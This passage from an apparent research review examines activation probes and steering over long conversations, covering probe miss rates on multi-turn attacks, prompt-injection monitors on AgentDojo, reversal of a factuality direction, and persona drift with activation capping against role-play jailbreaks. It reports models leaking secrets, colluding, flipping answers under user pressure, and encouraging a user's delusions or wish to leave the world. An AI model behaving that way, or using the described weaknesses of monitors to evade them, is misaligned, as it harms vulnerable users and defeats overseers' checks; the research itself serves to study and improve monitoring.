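| Linear, mean | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 35.9% | 3.3% |
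| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Rolling attention | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Linear, moving average then maximum | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention, maximum at test time | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Training on long inputs reduced the attention probe's miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3% on long attacks, but only from 35.9% to 29.3% on multi-turn attacks. Dilution by irrelevant text therefore can't be the main reason it misses multi-turn attacks. The rolling attention probe, which did very well on a million tokens of code, missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

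In an escalating conversation, the evidence of malicious intent may be spread over several turns, none alarming by itself. Harmless conversations about security contain many of the same terms as attacks, which could explain why the maximum rules flag about three quarters of them. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash made a fair number of errors of both kinds, so the task is hard even with full access to the text. Having only 41 multi-turn attacks in the training data may also have contributed to the probes' errors. The test set seems, from the rates, to include only 61 harmless conversations, so differences of a few percentage points are unreliable.

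A conversation can also change what a probe's direction represents, as happened with the factuality direction in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. If harmful text began to score lower than harmless text, changing the window or threshold would not correct the error.

### When averaging works better

The results for high-stakes interactions seem at first to contradict the Gemini study. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The synthetic training texts were about 20 to 200 words long. The test inputs were up to 4,000 tokens long and came from six other datasets, including medical records and chatbot conversations.

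The mean rule, the attention rule, and a similar rule that weights each token by its own score were among the best. The maximum and rolling-window rules did worse on most of the data. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The difference probably comes from the task. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, so averaging combines many pieces of weak evidence. The attacks in the Gemini study were short requests surrounded by unrelated code, and averaging mostly added noise. The inputs were also at most 4,000 tokens long, which limits how far unrelated text can dilute a score.

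Dilution could still occur at this scale. McKenzie and colleagues found that embedding a dangerous request in harmless text can lower the score, for example when a prompt asks for a travel itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people. In their most direct test of length, which used only the synthetic data, they trained probes on texts of one length and tested them on texts of other lengths. They found no significant effect on accuracy, but the texts ranged from only 20 to 200 words, so the result is weak evidence about inputs thousands of times longer.

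Reading only the last token avoids aggregation, but it relies on the model to carry the relevant information to the end. In the high-stakes study, it was consistently one of the worst choices. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that the last token of a response worked about as well as the average over all response tokens on data like the training set. On unfamiliar data, it worked less well than the average and was no more reliable than a token chosen at random.

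### Agent transcripts and long reasoning

False alarms also accumulate when an agent makes many model calls in a single task, because any call can trigger one. Gao calculates that if each call independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% for a task with 10 calls and 64% for a task with 20.

Gao also tested probes on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark for agents that use tools. The probes read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B after it had processed the injected text, and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attack. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack. Two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

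Good ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that a threshold will transfer to new tasks. The experiment didn't vary transcript length, so it doesn't show whether longer transcripts make the problem worse. It also had slightly fewer successful attacks than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

*ReProbe* (2025) reports results by length for a probe that judges the steps of a model's mathematical or logical reasoning. On solutions of up to eight steps, the probe did better than two reward models that score reasoning from the text, but on longer solutions it did only about as well. The comparison doesn't show whether activation drift made the probe worse, since the reward models may be better suited to longer solutions.

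Methods that don't use activations can also become much less accurate on longer inputs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing text-based methods for finding the decisive error in an agent's transcript were right 35–50% of the time on short transcripts and less than 15% on long ones. The task is harder on a long transcript for any method because there are more steps to choose from. A study of probes on transcripts should therefore include a text-based classifier for comparison, as the Gemini study did.

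A change in what the probe has to predict can also look like drift. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the reasoning setting rose from low to high. The researchers suggest "representation drift" as a cause, but the probes read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model started reasoning, so the extra context from reasoning can't have affected them. The higher setting did change which problems the model solved, and those outcomes may have been harder to predict from the prompt.

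In conversations between agents, the number of rounds can affect both the activations and the behaviour a probe is meant to detect. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) trains probes to predict when an agent will leak a secret, and gives leaking and non-leaking calls equal weight within each round. This should stop the probe from just learning which rounds have more leaks.

The monitors in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) measure each message's score in standard deviations above the mean for normal messages, then combine the scores over rounds and agents. If normal messages' scores rose by one standard deviation over a conversation, an ordinary late message would look as suspicious as a mildly unusual early one. Calculating the mean and standard deviation separately for each round would correct this, given enough normal messages from late rounds.

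## Can a concept's direction change meaning during a conversation?

It can, at least for some concepts in some conversations. The best evidence comes from Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who reported in January 2026 that the factuality direction in Gemma 3 can reverse.

### How to measure factuality during a conversation

The researchers needed a set of yes/no questions that had known answers and didn't favour either answer. They had a language model write the questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, and they removed ambiguous cases by hand. Some questions covered generic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others covered the topic of a conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

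They added each question to the context twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't have given. They then fit a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to get a direction and a score $\phi(q,a)$, which is high when answer $a$ to question $q$ looks factual.

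To summarise how well the direction separates the two answers, they used a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer and $a_i^{-}$ the wrong one. Suppose the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, even though a probe with a threshold of 0 would now reject both answers. The contribution becomes negative only if the wrong answer overtakes the correct one. A general preference for "Yes" also cancels out, because it helps on half of the questions and hurts equally on the other half.

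A factuality direction fitted without any earlier context reversed after an "opposite day" prompt, and so did a similar direction for ethics. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that both directions tracked the answer expected of the assistant, which is normally also the true or ethical one. To get a more robust factuality direction, they fitted one on generic questions both without context and after the opposite-day prompt, using the true answers as labels in both cases. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would classify one half of this training set correctly and the other half incorrectly.

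### What reversed and what did not

The main experiments replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. With the sturdier direction, the margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same through both conversations, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

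The stability of the generic facts is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the model layer partly by how well the direction classified generic questions in these same conversations. But that choice can't explain the contrast, since they found the same ordering in all layers from about a third of the way through the model, where factuality first became readable.

Gemma 3 27B's own answers changed too. The table shows how often they were correct.

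| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Always answering "Yes" would score about 50% on balanced questions, and so would guessing. A score of 0% on the chakra questions therefore means that the model answered every question wrong, whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". The consciousness result is weaker, because the drop is smaller and the labels are open to dispute. For example, a language model's denial that it has qualia is labeled factual, which some philosophers would question.

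The margin changed in a similar way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal doesn't depend on a script from elsewhere.

The effect may depend on the model's size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed the same pattern a little more weakly, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed hardly any reliable change. Larger models may adapt their activations more, or the smallest one may make less use of the conversation. In Qwen3 14B, the direction reversed on opposite day, but accuracy on the consciousness questions was only 52.2% even without context, so there was nothing to reverse in the longer test.

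### Consistency without labels does not help

One might hope to avoid the problem with a method that doesn't need truth labels. *Contrast-consistent search*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction along which the two answers to a question contradict each other. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of truth that it assigns to the two answers, it minimises

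$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2 .$$

The first term of the loss makes the probabilities sum to one, and the second keeps them away from one half. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and swapping them gives the same loss, so a direction can reverse completely and still be perfectly consistent.

Lampinen and colleagues ran the method 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. Without context, these directions were usually better than chance on the consciousness and chakra questions too. After a conversation, they often scored at or below chance on questions about its topic, and often below chance even on generic facts. The method was therefore less robust than the supervised direction, which still worked on generic facts.

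### Role-play, changed belief or the wrong label?

Lampinen and colleagues favour a *role-play* explanation, in which the activations follow whatever character the model is currently playing. If so, scores should switch as soon as the character changes, and a text that doesn't give the model a role should have little effect. If the conversation has instead altered what the model treats as true (a *changed belief*), the change should outlast a switch of speaker and also occur when the model merely reads the same claims.

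The direction may also never have represented factuality. It might track a property that coincides with the truth on the training questions, such as the answer the assistant would give. In that case, its scores should follow the model's own answers whether or not they are true.

The clearest evidence for role-play comes from a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, in which one claims to be conscious and the other denies it. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A lasting change of belief doesn't explain this well, because both speakers share the same preceding text.

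Stories also had much less effect than conversations. The scores hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested one. This is consistent with role-play, but it isn't strong evidence against changed belief, since a system that updates on evidence should ignore fiction as well. A sincere essay making the same false claims would be a better test.

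Role-play explains the last experiment less well. The researchers added a turn to the chakra conversation in which the user says the model is being evaluated, and the model then criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but didn't become positive, so the earlier text still had some influence after the role had changed. The researchers didn't expect the margin for generic facts to fall, but it did, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

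The wrong-label explanation is hard to rule out. In both main conversations, the direction kept its order on generic facts, which the model still answered correctly, and reversed on the conversation's topic, which the model mostly got wrong. Opposite day is the only case in which training forced the direction to differ from the model's answers. The explanation also fits role-play, because a new role could change the model's answers while the probe tracks them. Separating a factuality direction from an answer direction would require other situations in which a model gives wrong answers, such as when it is told to deceive a third party.

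A change of answer late in a conversation may not involve the truth direction. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) steered Gemma 3 along a "truthful" direction, which made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it from changing them when a user disagreed. Steering along a separate sycophancy direction greatly reduced the changes from right to wrong answers. The probe weights for the two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, so resisting a user's pressure seems to differ from representing the truth.

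Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and concepts, and they don't identify the mechanism behind the reversal. They measured activations after the answer had appeared in the text, so the experiments can't show that the model uses the factuality direction to choose its answer. Asking a question might also change the role the model is playing.

### Other evidence that content reorganises activations

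Activations can reorganise even when the model isn't playing a role. Lampinen and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2025), who gave models sequences generated by a random walk on a grid and found that the models' activations came to reflect the grid's structure. That structure must come from the context, since ordinary training text doesn't specify the grid.

In ordinary use, accumulated text also changes what models say. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated positions before and after a debate, an attempt at persuasion, or a period of reading or research. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after debating them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading political texts.

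Some of these changes went in the opposite direction to the text, so the total overstates how far the texts shifted the model towards the views they expressed. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its political positions after reading, but the net shift was only 7.2 percentage points towards conservatism after conservative texts and 1.4 towards progressivism after progressive ones.

During persuasion, models changed their stated positions mostly in the early rounds, but the actions they chose continued to change over ten rounds. When models read conservative texts, the shift generally grew between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, it usually appeared early or not at all.

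Geng and colleagues also masked the sentences most relevant to each question. After reading three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases on ten topics, and it still did so when the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. They attribute the shift to the broader framing of the texts. However, reading only the 50 most relevant sentences also produced a 90% change, so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text seems to be enough for this model. The study measured answers and actions but not activations, so it doesn't show whether the model adopted a new role or a new belief.

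### Context as evidence, steering as a prior

Even if a direction keeps its meaning, the effect of steering along it can depend on the context. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model this with a single formula. Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers in line with a concept, such as a narcissistic persona. Then

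$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples of the persona's answers in the context and $m$ is the strength of the steering vector. The constant $b$ describes the model's tendency without either influence, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how strongly steering and examples act. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior and the examples supply evidence.

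The researchers tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas and up to 128 examples. They fitted the constants on some steering strengths and predicted the rest. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. Setting the formula to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answers become more likely than not:

$$N^{*} = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

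For example, with $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the crossover comes at 16 examples without steering, 4 with $m = 1$ and 36 with $m = -1$. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Examples in the context | Steering against the persona ($m=-1$) | No steering | Steering towards it ($m=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

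Steering towards the persona raises the probability by 38 percentage points with 16 examples, but by only about 0.2 points with 100. The vector's effect on the log-odds is exactly the same in both cases, though someone who looked only at the answers might conclude that it had stopped working. In Bigelow and colleagues' data, the persona's answers were likewise close to certain in large contexts at every steering strength.

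If $a$ is fixed and positive, context can hide the effect of steering but can't reverse it. If the same vector pushes a model towards "Yes" in one context and towards "No" in another, $a$ must have changed sign. The formula doesn't allow for this, and the experiments behind it used long runs of examples that all supported the same persona, not conversations in which the model's role changed.

### The same vector, opposite effects

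Lampinen and colleagues did find such a change of sign. For this test, they fitted a new direction that predicts, from the token just before the answer, whether the correct answer will be "Yes". They fitted it on generic facts, again both without context and after the opposite-day prompt.

Without context, adding the vector pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on both the consciousness and the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same vector pushed Gemma towards "No" on the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, the vector pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on the consciousness questions, roughly as it had without context.

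A developer who tested the vector only on the consciousness conversation would not have seen the reversal, so one successful test in a long context gives little assurance about a different conversation of the same length. The experiment shows that the vector's causal effect depends on context. It doesn't establish that the factuality direction from the main experiments controls the model's answers, because this vector comes from a different token.

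### Why steering can stay stable over a long answer

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found no change in a direction's meaning when steering Qwen3-1.7B through long chains of reasoning. The method adds a fixed vector at paragraph breaks to stop the model from repeatedly checking its work on maths problems. Vitenko counted how many paragraphs began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait".

| Position in the answer | No steering | Steering | Random vector of the same length |
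|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Paragraphs 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Paragraphs 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The vector was as effective in the last group as in the first. This is compatible with the chakra result because a maths solution keeps the same task and role throughout, so starting to check a calculation means much the same in paragraph 50 as in paragraph 6. The chakra conversation moved the model into a role in which its normal answers no longer applied. The two results suggest that a vector's effect can reverse when the content changes, but does not necessarily weaken as more tokens of the same kind are added.

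The strength of the steering may also have helped its effect last. Vitenko scaled the added vector to match the activation's norm, so its relative size didn't shrink as norms grew. A weaker vector's effect might fade under the same conditions.

The position test capped answers at 6,144 tokens, so it covers only moderately long ones. Its measure of doubt also recognises only English expressions, so it would miss doubt expressed in Chinese. In separate tests on competition problems, the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers. Such switching probably affected the position test less, because most of its problems were easier, school-level ones.

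Steering could also cause trouble by leaving altered activations in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. To check this, Vitenko replayed 789 steered answers with and without the vector. For 99.1% of the tokens that didn't directly follow a steered paragraph break, the token's probabilities in the two runs were within 20% of each other. The altered activations therefore had little effect on later text, perhaps because paragraph breaks make up only about 3–5% of the tokens.

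In *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed vector fitted on reference texts becomes unreliable as a model's own output moves away from those texts. Their method instead computes the added vector from the current activation, and it produced better radiology reports than a fixed-vector method. On one dataset, a score for clinical content rose from 15.75 to 18.06 with one of the two models tested. But they also changed how training weighted important words, and they scored whole reports, so the results don't show that the fixed vectors got worse towards the end of a report.

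### Steering over many turns

A different weakness appears in conversations of 10 or 20 turns. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, with settings chosen on the first turn. The later turns were follow-up questions that required the model to remember the conversation. The table shows how many replies were both fluent and about the intended concept.

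| Method | First turn | Twentieth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance subspaces (the proposed method) | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-Act | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36% | 10% |

With the proposed method, the share of replies about the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the decline came from worse fluency, not weaker steering. Contrastive activation addition, which adds a fixed difference between two average activations, failed because the model got stuck repeating itself. Each steered reply stays in the context and can affect the next one, so side effects can build up even if the vector keeps its meaning.

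Vitenko cites another study in which editing the activation at every token made the output incoherent within a few turns. How often one steers may therefore matter a great deal, but the experiments also differ in model, task and vector. It would help to compare the effects of applying the same vector at every token and only at paragraph breaks.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes that measures of repetition between turns naturally rise as a conversation grows, since there is more earlier text to match. Its 5-turn and 10-turn tests therefore report the same measures for unsteered conversations as a baseline.

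Some of the loss over many turns comes from fitting the tool on short contexts. *DIAL* (2026) trains a steering method on single replies and applies it at every token. In a conversation made of ten benchmark requests, the method's overall score from the second turn onwards was 0.65 lower than when the model received the same requests separately. The requests were identical, so the earlier turns must have caused the drop.

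Adding earlier conversation turns to half of the training requests largely fixed the problem. The retrained version's overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while the original's fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. The long conversation was outside the original steering method's training distribution, but it still contained enough usable information for a method trained on such contexts.

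Fitting a vector in a longer context is not a reliable substitute for this kind of training. Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than vectors of the same length computed from a single question, but could not explain why. The success of *DIAL* also does not show that training on long contexts would prevent a reversal, because its benchmark requests did not draw the model into a new role the way the chakra conversation did.

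## Does a model's persona drift over a long conversation?

Chatbots normally answer as the helpful assistant character that developers train them to play. *Persona drift* is movement away from this character during a conversation. Three open-weight models drifted in conversations about emotional problems and AI consciousness, but hardly at all in conversations about coding.

### Building the Assistant Axis

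To measure this drift, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in activation space that separates the default assistant from other characters. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded in four steps:

1. With a language model's help, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the conversation.
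2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under all five prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. It also answered the questions as itself.
3. Another language model judged how fully each response played the role, and the researchers dropped responses that didn't.
4. They averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens in the remaining responses to get a *role vector*. Full and partial role-play had separate vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463.

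Principal component analysis then found the directions in which these vectors vary most. Four components covered 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component had characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the reviewers' end. On the next nine components, it lay somewhere in the middle.

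The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* more directly, as a difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r ,$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar{h}_1,\dots,\bar{h}_R$ are the vectors of the fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. To follow a conversation, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply and projected the average on the axis. A lower projection means a less assistant-like reply.

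Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour as expected. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to be a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant end made all three models less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with a role-play prompt.

The axis is still a rough summary. It contrasts the assistant with an average of very different characters, so a low projection doesn't indicate which character the model is playing. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction of the assistant persona. Its experiments with steering sparse-autoencoder features suggest that role-play relies partly on the same mechanisms as storytelling. A drop in the projection might therefore reflect a more literary style as well as a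 change of character.

### Which conversations cause drift?

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations each about coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI. The projection fell slightly in coding and writing but stayed in the assistant's normal range. It fell much further in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

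The projection fell within individual conversations, so the fall in the average can't be entirely due to some conversations ending sooner than others. That could still contribute, because the averages for late turns include only the conversations that lasted that long. If the calmer conversations ended sooner, the average would fall even if no single conversation drifted.

The projection tended to be low after demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its experiences, requests for a particular writer's voice, and emotional disclosures. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept it high.

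Some replies at low projections were harmful. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied that the user wasn't losing touch with reality. In another, Llama slowly took on the role of a close companion and then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

To test the link on a larger scale, the researchers used two-turn conversations. The first turn gave the model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, and the second made a harmful request. The projection on the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the second, so it explains about 15–27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends on the character. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. First replies near the assistant end very rarely led to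 harmful answers. The experiment assigned roles by prompt, so it shows that position on the axis matters, but not how often ordinary conversations drift far enough to be dangerous.

### Activation capping

*Activation capping* sets a minimum for the projection. With $v$ scaled to length one and a minimum of $\tau$, it replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0) .$$

Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 4$. The activation (6, 3) has a projection of 6, which is above $\tau$, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation (1, 3) has a projection of 1, so capping adds 3 along the axis and produces (4, 3). Ordinary steering would add the same vector to both activations.

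Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 role-play jailbreaks, prompts that use a character to get around a model's safety training, the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%. Anthropic's plain-language summary gives roughly 50%. The models' overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

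The cap may change many ordinary replies. The researchers set $\tau$ at about the average projection of normal assistant responses. If these projections are spread evenly around their average, about half are below the cap even when nothing is wrong. The benchmarks suggest that this does little harm, but they consist of short tasks and would not show, for example, whether a capped model writes worse fiction.

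The 60% figure also comes from jailbreaks, not from gradual drift. The evidence for long conversations is a few replays with the same user messages. With the cap, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

### Drift from instructions in 2024

Earlier work studied drift from a character or rule in the system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as answering in French or sounding joyful. They then went back to each round, replaced the last message with a test question and checked whether the reply still followed the instruction.

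Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and started to follow the other copy's. GPT-3.5 drifted too.

Li and colleagues propose that the drift is caused by *attention decay*, a fall in the share of attention that goes to the system prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, this share would shrink with every new token. In the head they examined, it stayed almost constant within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, so the number of tokens alone can't explain the decline. They suggest that a model's own text stays within a narrow range of directions in activation space, while the other speaker's text adds new directions.

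They hypothesize that attention decay causes drift, but they observed only that the two occur together. They measured the decay in one attention head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. Their remedy, which increases attention to the system prompt, balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives. This doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because more attention to an instruction could make a model follow it more closely whatever caused the drift.

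Attention decay, at least in this form, also can't explain the drift along the Assistant Axis, because the models in those conversations had no system prompt.

### What happens when models talk to each other?

Conversations between models can drift in consistent directions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Over 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbolic messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, by analogy with the states that a physical system settles into.

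Ko and Geiping looked for such states in 20-turn debates on controversial topics. They did this by turning each reply into a text embedding, a vector that summarises its content and style, and did not measure the models' activations. When two copies of the same model debated, with or without assigned sides, the replies started in a region common to all models and then moved apart, towards regions typical of each model.

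Their main measure of separation sets too low a threshold. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and treats any value above 1 as separation. But that distance includes the spread of both groups, so two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The plotted paths separate, so the regions may well exist, but the scores don't show how distinct they are.

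When different models debated, each usually ended up closer to its partner's region. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the final replies of models A and B when each debates a copy of itself, and $m$ the final reply of A when it debates B. The pull of B on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2} ,$$

which is 0 if A doesn't move towards $s_B$ and 1 if it moves the whole way. Claude Haiku moved the least, with an average of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the most, with 0.67. Chance can account for some of this pull. If $s_A$ happens to be an unusual reply for model A, a more typical $m$ will look like a move towards B.

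The behavioural evidence that one model influences another is easier to interpret. When paired with a copy of itself, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation far more than any other model did, and models that debated it started to do the same.

### Drift in long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether long coding sessions change how models reply. They copied a real session at 12 points and added a personal question to each copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" The original session continued without these questions, so one test couldn't affect the next.

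A language model then scored each reply from 0 to 3. A reply that denies having preferences gets a 3, and one that simply names Python gets a 0. The *drift gap* is the average score after meaningless filler text of the same length minus the average score after the real session.

In the main comparison, 23 models received the same 1,242-turn session between Claude and a programmer. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. It ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 across the 22 models tested at all 12 points. Kimi K2.6, tested at only one point, had a gap of +1.00. The table shows six of the models.

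| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.1 had gaps near zero for different reasons. Llama denied having preferences in both conditions, while Opus already scored below 1 after filler, so its score had little room to fall.

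All 23 models read a transcript that Claude had produced, so some may have picked up Claude's style instead of drifting by themselves. Scores on simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, hardly changed, which suggests the session hadn't made the models worse in general.

The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions from 29 donors. The average gap was only 0.165, and it varied by judge, from −0.12 to +0.17 across five judges, with a combined value of 0.04. The ranking of models was more stable than the size of the gap. In later tests on newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01.

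A short reminder raised the scores almost to the maximum, but this result overstates its value as a remedy. The reminder states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which is nearly the answer the judge rewards. Reminders on unrelated subjects, such as unit conversion, also raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score, from 1.54 to about 2.

When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command and nothing else, the four Claude models in the main comparison also broke this rule more often after the same coding session than after filler.

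### Do the results on coding conflict?

Lu and colleagues measured activations while models answered coding questions, and the projection stayed in the assistant's normal range. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask models about themselves, and found that coding had changed most models' replies. One of their questions was what the model would redesign about itself, which resembles the demands for self-reflection that lowered the projection. A model could therefore stay in character while it codes and still answer a question about itself differently afterwards.

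The measures also rest on different definitions of the assistant's character. Saying that it likes Python would lower a model's score from the judge, but the model may be just as helpful and professional as before, and its activations needn't move towards those of a model playing a ghost or a bard.

Qwen 3 32B's drift gap was positive in all 57 sessions, averaging 0.47. The coding session also lowered its projection on the Assistant Axis compared with a fresh chat, so its activations moved somewhat. When Ding and colleagues steered the model back along the axis, the projection recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24.

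This suggests the axis doesn't control the behaviour the judge scored. The test was limited, though. It added a vector at only one layer, while Lu and colleagues needed to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. There was also no check on whether the steered text was still fluent.

The two findings seem compatible, since a model whose projection is normal during a coding task may still answer a personal question differently than it would in a fresh chat.

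### Is it the length or the user's messages?

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, persona drift varied greatly with the conversation's subject over the same range of turns, so length alone does not explain it. Drift can also reverse as a conversation grows. In one example, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped immediately. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. This fits the role-play explanation of the factuality reversals in Gemma 3.

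Lu and colleagues also tried to predict each reply's projection from the preceding user message. An embedding of that message explained 53–77% of the variance in the projection, but only about 10% of the variance in its change since the previous reply. They conclude that the projection depends more on the latest message than on its previous value.

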